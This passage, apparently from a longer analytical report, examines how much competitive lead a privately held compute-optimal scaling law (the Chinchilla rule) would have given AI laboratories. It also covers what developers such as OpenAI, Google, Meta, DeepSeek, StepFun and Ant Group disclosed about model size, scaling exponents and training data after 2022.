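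That share is uncertain because the total rests on experiments with models of under 30 million parameters, extrapolated to budgets thousands of times larger. When the researchers changed the gap between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to about 36,000. The 3.7 comes from algebra and doesn't change, so its share ranges from roughly 12% to 21%.

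### Converting the gain into months

Ho and colleagues find that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds a slower improvement of 2.1-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the law's compute saving by the logarithm of either yearly improvement factor gives the number of years ordinary research would take to match that saving.

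A rival can also catch up by buying more chips. Forethought cites estimates that training compute grew fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute required by a factor of three a year, which together are equivalent to a 12-fold annual increase in compute. The last column uses that combined rate to give the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present position.

| Gain | Where it arises | Algorithmic progress, halving every 8 months | Algorithmic progress, 2.1 times a year | Compute and algorithms together |
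|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | GPT-3, corrected | 6 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| 2.0 | Gopher, corrected | 8 months | 11 months | 3 months |
| 2.6 | GPT-3, original | 11 months | 15 months | 5 months |
| 3.4 | Gopher, original | 14 months | 20 months | 6 months |
| 4.9 | 100 times GPT-3, corrected | 18 months | 26 months | 8 months |
| 12 | 100 times GPT-3, original | 29 months | 40 months | 12 months |

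The last column gives the best estimate of how far ahead the secret would have put its owner. A lead of two or three months over a rival with equal funding is a real advantage, but it is shorter than the other delays in this history, such as the year DeepMind waited before announcing Gopher.

But the lead would last longer than two or three months. The leader's budget would also keep growing, so a rival would fall further behind until it learned the rule.

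These conversions are rough. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the halving time runs from about 4.5 to 14 months, so GPT-3's 1.6-fold gain equals roughly 3 to 10 months of progress. They also involve some double counting, because the measured progress includes the effect of DeepMind's correction. Rivals without the correction would have improved a little more slowly than the rates suggest.

The saving in size can be converted in the same way. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* cites a Tsinghua University study that found the number of parameters needed for a given capability halves about every 3.5 months. At that pace, a model that matches another at a quarter of the size is about 7 months ahead. The rate may be too fast for 2021, because the study covers more recent open models, whose developers were also shrinking them by other means, such as training small models to imitate large ones.

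### Did anyone else know before March 2022?

At least one laboratory, DeepMind, certainly held the rule in private. It must have trusted the results of its small runs before it committed as much compute to Chinchilla as it had used for Gopher. Judging by Gopher's training time, Chinchilla would have taken about six weeks to train on similar hardware. DeepMind therefore knew the rule for at least six weeks before publishing it, and probably for some months.

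For the others, the best evidence is the models they built. Most developers of large dense models in 2021 trained them on two tokens per parameter or fewer, which a company that knew the rule would be unlikely to do. This is good evidence that Microsoft, Nvidia, AI21 Labs and Inspur did not know it, at least when they planned those runs.

Google's case is more interesting because DeepMind belonged to the same parent company. Google published PaLM, which was trained on 1.4 tokens per parameter, in April 2022, days after DeepMind's paper. Ho and colleagues think Google probably trained it before the updated laws existed. If the PaLM team heard about DeepMind's finding at all, they heard too late to change the largest training run anyone had described by then. Based on the figures above, Google could have matched PaLM with a third to three-fifths of the compute.

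The clearest testimony from OpenAI is Diogo Almeida's admission, reported in *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, that he too had missed the problem. He was only one employee, writing years later, but his admission is more believable than a claim to have known all along because it does him no credit. It does not establish when OpenAI first noticed the problem. There seems to be no public, dated document from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic that shows anyone there using the new ratio before March 2022.

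The argument that someone knew the law and kept it secret rests mostly on what developers did not publish. In *Is the scaling race finally on*, a post on the forum LessWrong from spring 2022, an outside observer recalled predicting a year earlier that a phase of massive scaling would come. Developers had since replicated GPT-3 repeatedly, but nobody had gone far beyond its size "and published what they found". The observer thought DeepMind's paper explained this.

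Laboratories that had privately discovered the rule would have stopped enlarging their models, but so would laboratories that were short of chips, busy turning GPT-3 into a product, or unable to spread a larger network across their machines. The pause was also incomplete, since Megatron-Turing NLG was three times GPT-3's size. OpenAI announced no larger dense model in this period, which is compatible with private knowledge of the rule but is very weak evidence for it.

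A high ratio of tokens to parameters can also mislead. Google trained T5 on about 90 tokens per parameter in 2019, well above DeepMind's ratio, but nobody takes this as a sign that Google had found the rule. A developer can train a small model for a long time because it wants a small model. Only a series of runs comparing different sizes at the same compute would prove that a laboratory knew the rule, and records of such runs are internal.

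### What would have limited the advantage

The first constraint is the supply of text. No smaller model trained on the same 300 billion tokens can match GPT-3's predicted loss, because shrinking the model adds to the loss from limited size and leaves the loss from limited data unchanged. A laboratory that knew the secret law but had no more text would have gained nothing unless it trained on its existing text more than once.

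The leader would not have needed the full 800 billion tokens to benefit, however. With 500 billion, the corrected formula gives a model of 69 billion parameters that matches GPT-3 at a gain of 1.5, nearly all of the available 1.6. Finding enough text would have been harder at larger scales. At 100 times GPT-3's compute, the best model would train on about 10 trillion tokens, and DeepMind was already repeating parts of its collection to reach 1.4 trillion for Chinchilla. To get the large gains in the tables, the leader would have had to collect text that rivals didn't think they needed, and collecting so much of it might have made them curious.

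The secret would have been worth most to organisations that were already rich, because the gain multiplies whatever compute a laboratory has. At the scale of GPT-3 or Gopher, a rival could have cancelled the advantage with twice as many processors. On the corrected figures, even with the secret, EleutherAI, which was short of processors, would have needed more than half of GPT-3's compute to match it.

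How long the secret could have lasted depends mainly on how soon others would have rediscovered the law, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI's flawed rule stood for 26 months before anyone published a correction, even though the 2020 paper contained visible signs of trouble. This suggests that researchers don't readily recheck a result that seems to work. But testing the rule took little compute. DeepMind compared the two rules directly using two models trained with about 10^21 operations each, roughly 0.3% of GPT-3's compute. Epoch AI also cites a 2023 study by Anil and colleagues and a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues that both support growing parameters and tokens at roughly equal rates. Those groups knew what answer to expect, so their results are weak evidence of how soon someone would have thought to check.

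Rivals' reasons to question the 2020 exponents were growing quickly. The waste was easy to overlook at GPT-3's scale, but at PaLM's it came to more than 40% of a much larger bill, and a developer who followed the exponents further would have seen higher loss than predicted. Companies with paying users also had reason to try smaller models trained for longer, because these are cheaper to run, and would then have noticed how well they performed.

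An employee who joined another laboratory could have revealed the rule in an afternoon. The engineering knowledge needed to train a huge model takes years to acquire, but this rule fits in one sentence. The employee would not need the formula, because the ratio of training data to model size hardly changes with the compute budget. Researchers changed laboratories often enough that a secret known to a whole training team was unlikely to stay inside one company for long.

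Competitors would also have found hints in the leader's own models. Announcing that a 70-billion-parameter model had beaten one with 280 billion would have revealed most of the secret, so the laboratory would have had to hide its model's size and the amount of training text. If it sold access, customers could still have measured how fast the model produced text and compared its price with rivals' prices. High speed and a low price could have come from better chips or software, but they would have given competitors a reason to test smaller models.

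If DeepMind had not published the rule in March 2022, a reasonable guess is that the rule would have stayed private for another year, perhaps two. About ten organisations could by then train models on GPT-3's scale, compared with one or two when OpenAI published its advice, so the next discovery would probably have taken less than the 26 months the first one took. This guess is weak because it rests on a single case.

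## What did laboratories stop publishing after 2022, and did it keep scaling laws secret?

In 2023, OpenAI and Google stopped publishing the size of their best models and the amount of text and compute used to train them. They did not keep the scaling laws secret. Google publicly confirmed that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, and Meta and several Chinese companies published their own fitted exponents, some for questions DeepMind had not studied in 2022. Outsiders mainly lost the ability to check how the leading laboratories applied the laws, and they also lost most information about the training text.

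### What the reports contained

DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021, and Fortune (2021) reported that the model had 280 billion parameters. TechCrunch noted that Google gave no parameter count when it launched PaLM 2 in May 2023. The table compares what developers disclosed before and after this change. Gemini is the model family Google introduced at the end of 2023, and Llama 3 is Meta's 2024 family, whose parameters the company released to the public.

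| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Scaling exponents | Data mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | In OpenAI's 2020 papers | Shares by source |
| Gopher and Chinchilla (2021, 2022) | 280 billion and 70 billion | 300 billion and 1.4 trillion | About 5.8 × 10^23 each | About 0.50 for both model size and tokens | Shares by source |
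| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Not given | Not given | Not given | A formula without its values | Public and licensed data, no shares |
| PaLM 2 (May 2023) | Not given | Not given | More than PaLM | Roughly equal growth | Kinds of text |
| Gemini 1.0 (December 2023) | Smallest versions only | Not given | Not given | A reference to DeepMind's method | Kinds of data |
| Llama 3 (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.53 for tokens | Shares by subject |

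According to Google's report *Gemini* (2023), the company used DeepMind's 2022 approach to choose the number of tokens for its largest models. It trained the smaller ones on far more tokens to get better performance for a given running cost. The report omits the token counts and gives the sizes of only the two Nano versions, 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. These run on customers' own devices, where a model's size would be hard to hide.

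Earlier reports had gaps too. Huawei and Naver, for example, left it unclear how much text their largest models were trained on. OpenAI differed in that it announced that it had decided to withhold details about GPT-4.

### GPT-4: a prediction without its numbers

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, hardware, training compute, data set construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI says it plans to share more with outside parties who can advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. Either reason would lead OpenAI to withhold the same details, so outsiders can't tell how much each influenced the decision. The safety reason is also hard to assess because OpenAI doesn't explain what harm disclosing a parameter count could do.

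OpenAI did publish evidence for the claim that loss falls predictably. It trained small models by the same methods as GPT-4, fitted a curve to their results and extended it:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here c is the irreducible loss, as in the formula of Henighan and colleagues. The small models each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI reports that its prediction, made shortly after the large run began and without looking at partial results, was accurate.

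OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a test of writing short computer programs. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and based its predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI published the result for one group and said the other five predictions were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

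A rival could learn from this that the curves stay reliable over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, which is valuable to anyone about to pay for a very large run. But the rival would not learn the curve itself, because OpenAI left out the values of a, b and c, gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and measured the loss on its own private code.

The published graph reveals little about GPT-4's size. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) combines the curve with OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws and estimates that the model has about 17 trillion parameters and was trained on 28 trillion tokens. That training would take about 2.9 × 10^27 operations, more than 140 times Forethought's estimate for GPT-4. Both figures are outsiders' estimates, and the gap between them suggests that OpenAI succeeded in hiding the model's size, at least at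 first.

### PaLM 2: the rule without the size

Google published the scaling principle behind PaLM 2 but withheld the numbers. Synced's *Google's PaLM 2 Technical Report Details the New Model Family's Research Advances* (2023) says Google's team concluded that data size matters at least as much as model size, and that the two should grow roughly 1:1. The team contrasted this with common approaches that enlarge models up to three times as fast as data sets. OpenAI's 2020 exponents for model size and data size, 0.73 and 0.27, differ by a factor of 2.7. On its web page *PaLM 2*, Google adds that scaling this way made the new model smaller than PaLM.

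Fourteen months after DeepMind's paper, Google, which could afford to check the rule at large scale, had told its competitors that it agreed. Google and DeepMind had the same parent company, so this confirmation was less independent than one from OpenAI would have been.

According to TechCrunch, the DeepMind vice president Zoubin Ghahramani told reporters that "parameter count is not really a useful way of thinking about the capabilities" of models. Chinchilla outperformed the larger Gopher, which supports his point. But anyone who knows the parameter count and the approximate scaling rule can estimate the training tokens, the compute and the cost of serving customers. That would be a good commercial reason to withhold the count, though Google did not give this reason.

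The same month, CNBC reported from internal documents that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters, a figure that had been secret. Google declined to comment. The trade magazine Computing repeated CNBC's figure of 3.6 trillion tokens for the training text in *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors*.

These figures imply that training took 7.3 × 10^24 operations, nearly three times as many as PaLM, and used 10.6 tokens per parameter, about half of DeepMind's ratio of 20. With the same compute, DeepMind's ratio would give a model of about 250 billion parameters trained on 4.9 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's corrected version of DeepMind's formula predicts that this model's loss would be only about 0.02% lower. If the leak was accurate, it revealed how much compute Google had used but gave no sign that Google had a better scaling law than the public one.

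### The laws that stayed public

Meta published the fullest account of how a developer sized a very large model. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its researchers trained networks of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 operations. They fitted a parabola to the results for each budget, as in DeepMind's second method. The best number of tokens grew as

D = 0.29 × C^0.53

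so model size grew as about C^0.47. Extending the line to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly 4,000 times the largest test budget, gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 per parameter. Meta chose 405 billion and 15.6 trillion, since the curves were so flat near their lowest points that a small departure would cost little.

The printed formula doesn't reproduce that answer. At Meta's budget, 0.29 × C^0.53 gives about 10.5 trillion tokens, which would leave enough compute for a model of about 600 billion parameters. Rounding can explain only part of the gap, since even the largest values that round to 0.29 and 0.53 give about 14.3 trillion tokens. A rival could copy the figure of 402 billion parameters, but it would need to fit its own curve for a different budget.

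Meta also published a way to forecast test scores. It first related training compute to the probability a model gives to the correct answers. It then related that probability to accuracy, partly using results from its older Llama 2 models. The forecast only slightly underestimated the final model's score on ARC Challenge, a science test.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own study of scaling laws early in 2024. It covered how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data, and how to set the learning rate and the batch size, two settings that had led OpenAI to a wrong conclusion in 2020. Two other Chinese companies followed in 2025. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes StepFun's experiments and restates DeepSeek's formulas, and *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Ant Group's experiments.

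| Developer | Model size | Tokens | Best learning rate | Best batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2024 | Close to C^0.5 | Close to C^0.5 | C^-0.125 | C^0.327 |
| Meta, 2024 | C^0.47 | C^0.53 | Not given | Not given |
| StepFun, 2025 | Not studied | Not studied | N^-0.713 × D^0.307 | D^0.571 |
| Ant Group, 2025, dense models | C^0.54 | C^0.46 | Graph only | Graph only |
| Ant Group, 2025, sparse models | C^0.51 | C^0.49 | C^-0.153 | C^0.364 |

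(Ant Group measures model size by the operations per token, following DeepSeek, instead of by the number of parameters.)

Every exponent for model size in the table is far from OpenAI's 0.73. Ant Group's formulas also come close to DeepMind's ratio. For a dense model at 10^22 operations, they give about 19 tokens per parameter, assuming six operations per parameter per token.

The formulas for learning rate and batch size agree less well. With a hundred times the compute, DeepSeek's formulas would cut the learning rate by 44% and make batches 4.5 times as large. Ant Group's formulas for sparse models would cut the rate by 51% and make batches 5.4 times as large. StepFun's would cut it by 61% and make batches 3.7 times as large, if parameters and tokens grow by the same factor.

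Such settings can matter as much as how the budget is divided. Li and colleagues at StepFun trained 120 versions of a billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each, changing only the learning rate and batch size. The settings from their own formula gave a loss 0.09% above the lowest they found, while those from DeepSeek's formula gave a loss 0.93% above it. For comparison, dividing GPT-3's budget correctly would have lowered its predicted loss by about 0.8%. The test is somewhat unfair to DeepSeek because StepFun used its own training schedule, and its researchers found that a different schedule shifts the best learning rate. StepFun published its formula, which came from 3,700 training runs that took nearly a million hours of processor time.

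Ant Group's most valuable result is a comparison of dense models with sparse, or mixture-of-experts, models. Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models to measure how much compute a dense model needs to match a sparse one. The sparse models' advantage grew with the compute budget, and also as each token used a smaller share of the experts. They predicted that a dense model would need more than seven times as much compute to match a sparse model trained with 10^22 operations that uses about 3% of its experts for each token.

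They then tested the prediction. A sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, using 0.85 billion for each token, slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion after both had trained on the same trillion tokens. This gain is much larger than the factor of 1.6 or 2.0 that DeepMind's rule would have brought over GPT-3 or Gopher. But it counts only arithmetic, and the sparse model needs nearly three times as much memory for its parameters.

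Sparse models also change the best ratio of training tokens to parameters. Ant Group's formulas give about 62 tokens for each active parameter at 10^22 operations, three times the figure for dense models. A developer who applied the 2022 rule to active parameters would train on too little text.

Researchers have continued to publish work on scaling laws in 2026. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) tests StepFun's formula on models below 59 million parameters. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) splits the data term of the loss formula into the number of updates and the batch size, a distinction OpenAI drew in 2020.

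### Why developers train far beyond 20 tokens per parameter

DeepMind's rule leaves out the cost of using a model after training. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore fixed the loss and looked for the model with the lowest total cost:

total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × S

S is the number of tokens the model will process for its users over its lifetime. The first term is the compute used for training, and the second is the compute used to serve users. If S is small compared with D, DeepMind's rule is still nearly right. As S grows, shrinking N and making up for the lost quality with more training text reduces total compute.

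In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model trained by DeepMind's rule and expects to process 2 trillion tokens for users. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer reaches that quality with 17% less total compute. In another, the developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects to process 10 trillion tokens. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text reduces total compute by 28%.

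Sardana and colleagues used DeepMind's original constants. Epoch AI's corrected constants make the argument stronger. With these, the model that matches the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens, and uses the least total compute over the same 10 trillion tokens of use, has about 12 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens, or 200 tokens per parameter. It uses about 41% less compute than the larger model.

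The calculation assumes that the developer can forecast demand before training and that two models with the same loss are equally useful. It also assumes that small models keep improving as they are trained on more text. To check this last assumption, the researchers trained 47 models with 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling across that range, although only the smallest model size, 150 million parameters, was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. But formulas fitted to ordinary ratios overestimated the benefit of extra text at extreme ratios, and no version of the formula matched the smallest model's longest runs.

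Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 well into that range, at about 1,900 tokens per parameter. It says its smaller models perform better than compute-optimal models that use the same amount of compute to run.

A competitor today would therefore gain little from the 2022 rule, even if it were still secret. It would gain more from a reliable law for very long training runs, or from a better choice of training text. Meta attributes Llama 3's improvement over its predecessors mainly to better, more varied data and larger training runs. It published the final data mix, which was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. It chose this mix by training small models on different mixes and predicting how a large model would perform on them.

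Findings about training data at one model size can also fail to hold at another. When Meta added extra mathematics practice material at the end of training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school problems rose by 24%, but the largest model's score barely improved. So a leaked recipe for a small model could mislead a rival building a large one.

### Did withholding work?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. Anthropic publishes system cards for its Claude models but did not submit a report to the index, so the researchers collected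 the company's disclosures themselves.

Part of the drop may come from changes to the index, since Wan's team replaced many of its questions in 2025. But some companies did become more secretive. For example, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores also predate the flagship models of 2026, so they can't show whether disclosure has since improved.

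Open-weight developers appear less transparent in the index than in their scaling papers. A company can publish its scaling exponents and model parameters while disclosing little about where its training text came from. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 points, below the five large American companies in the middle of the ranking as a group. Meta's score halved in a year.

Wan and colleagues measured what laboratories disclose, not what their competitors know. The evidence about competitors' knowledge varies with the kind of information. Keeping the budget rule secret would have been pointless after March 2022, and Google's statements about PaLM 2 and Gemini suggest that it followed the published scaling law in its private work. The PaLM 2 leak also supports this, but it is a single case from 2023.

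Laboratories that stopped publishing model sizes and compute seem to have kept those figures secret without keeping rivals far behind. Sixteen months after OpenAI's report on GPT-4, Meta published a model of similar ability with nearly all its training figures. The largest Llama 3 scored 87.3% on the MMLU exam benchmark, against 85.1% for a later version of GPT-4. Meta used about twice the compute that Forethought estimates for GPT-4, and the extra compute may have made up for what Meta didn't know. Nobody knows how much sooner Meta would have caught up if OpenAI had published everything.

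Laboratories have probably been most successful at keeping their training text secret. Outsiders can use small experiments to work out how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text, as several companies did, but they can't reconstruct a competitor's collection of licensed, filtered and artificially generated text from its model's answers. Laboratories may also have better scaling laws than the published ones for choosing that text, for sparse models or for very long training. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish the benefit of such a law from that of more chips or better engineers.
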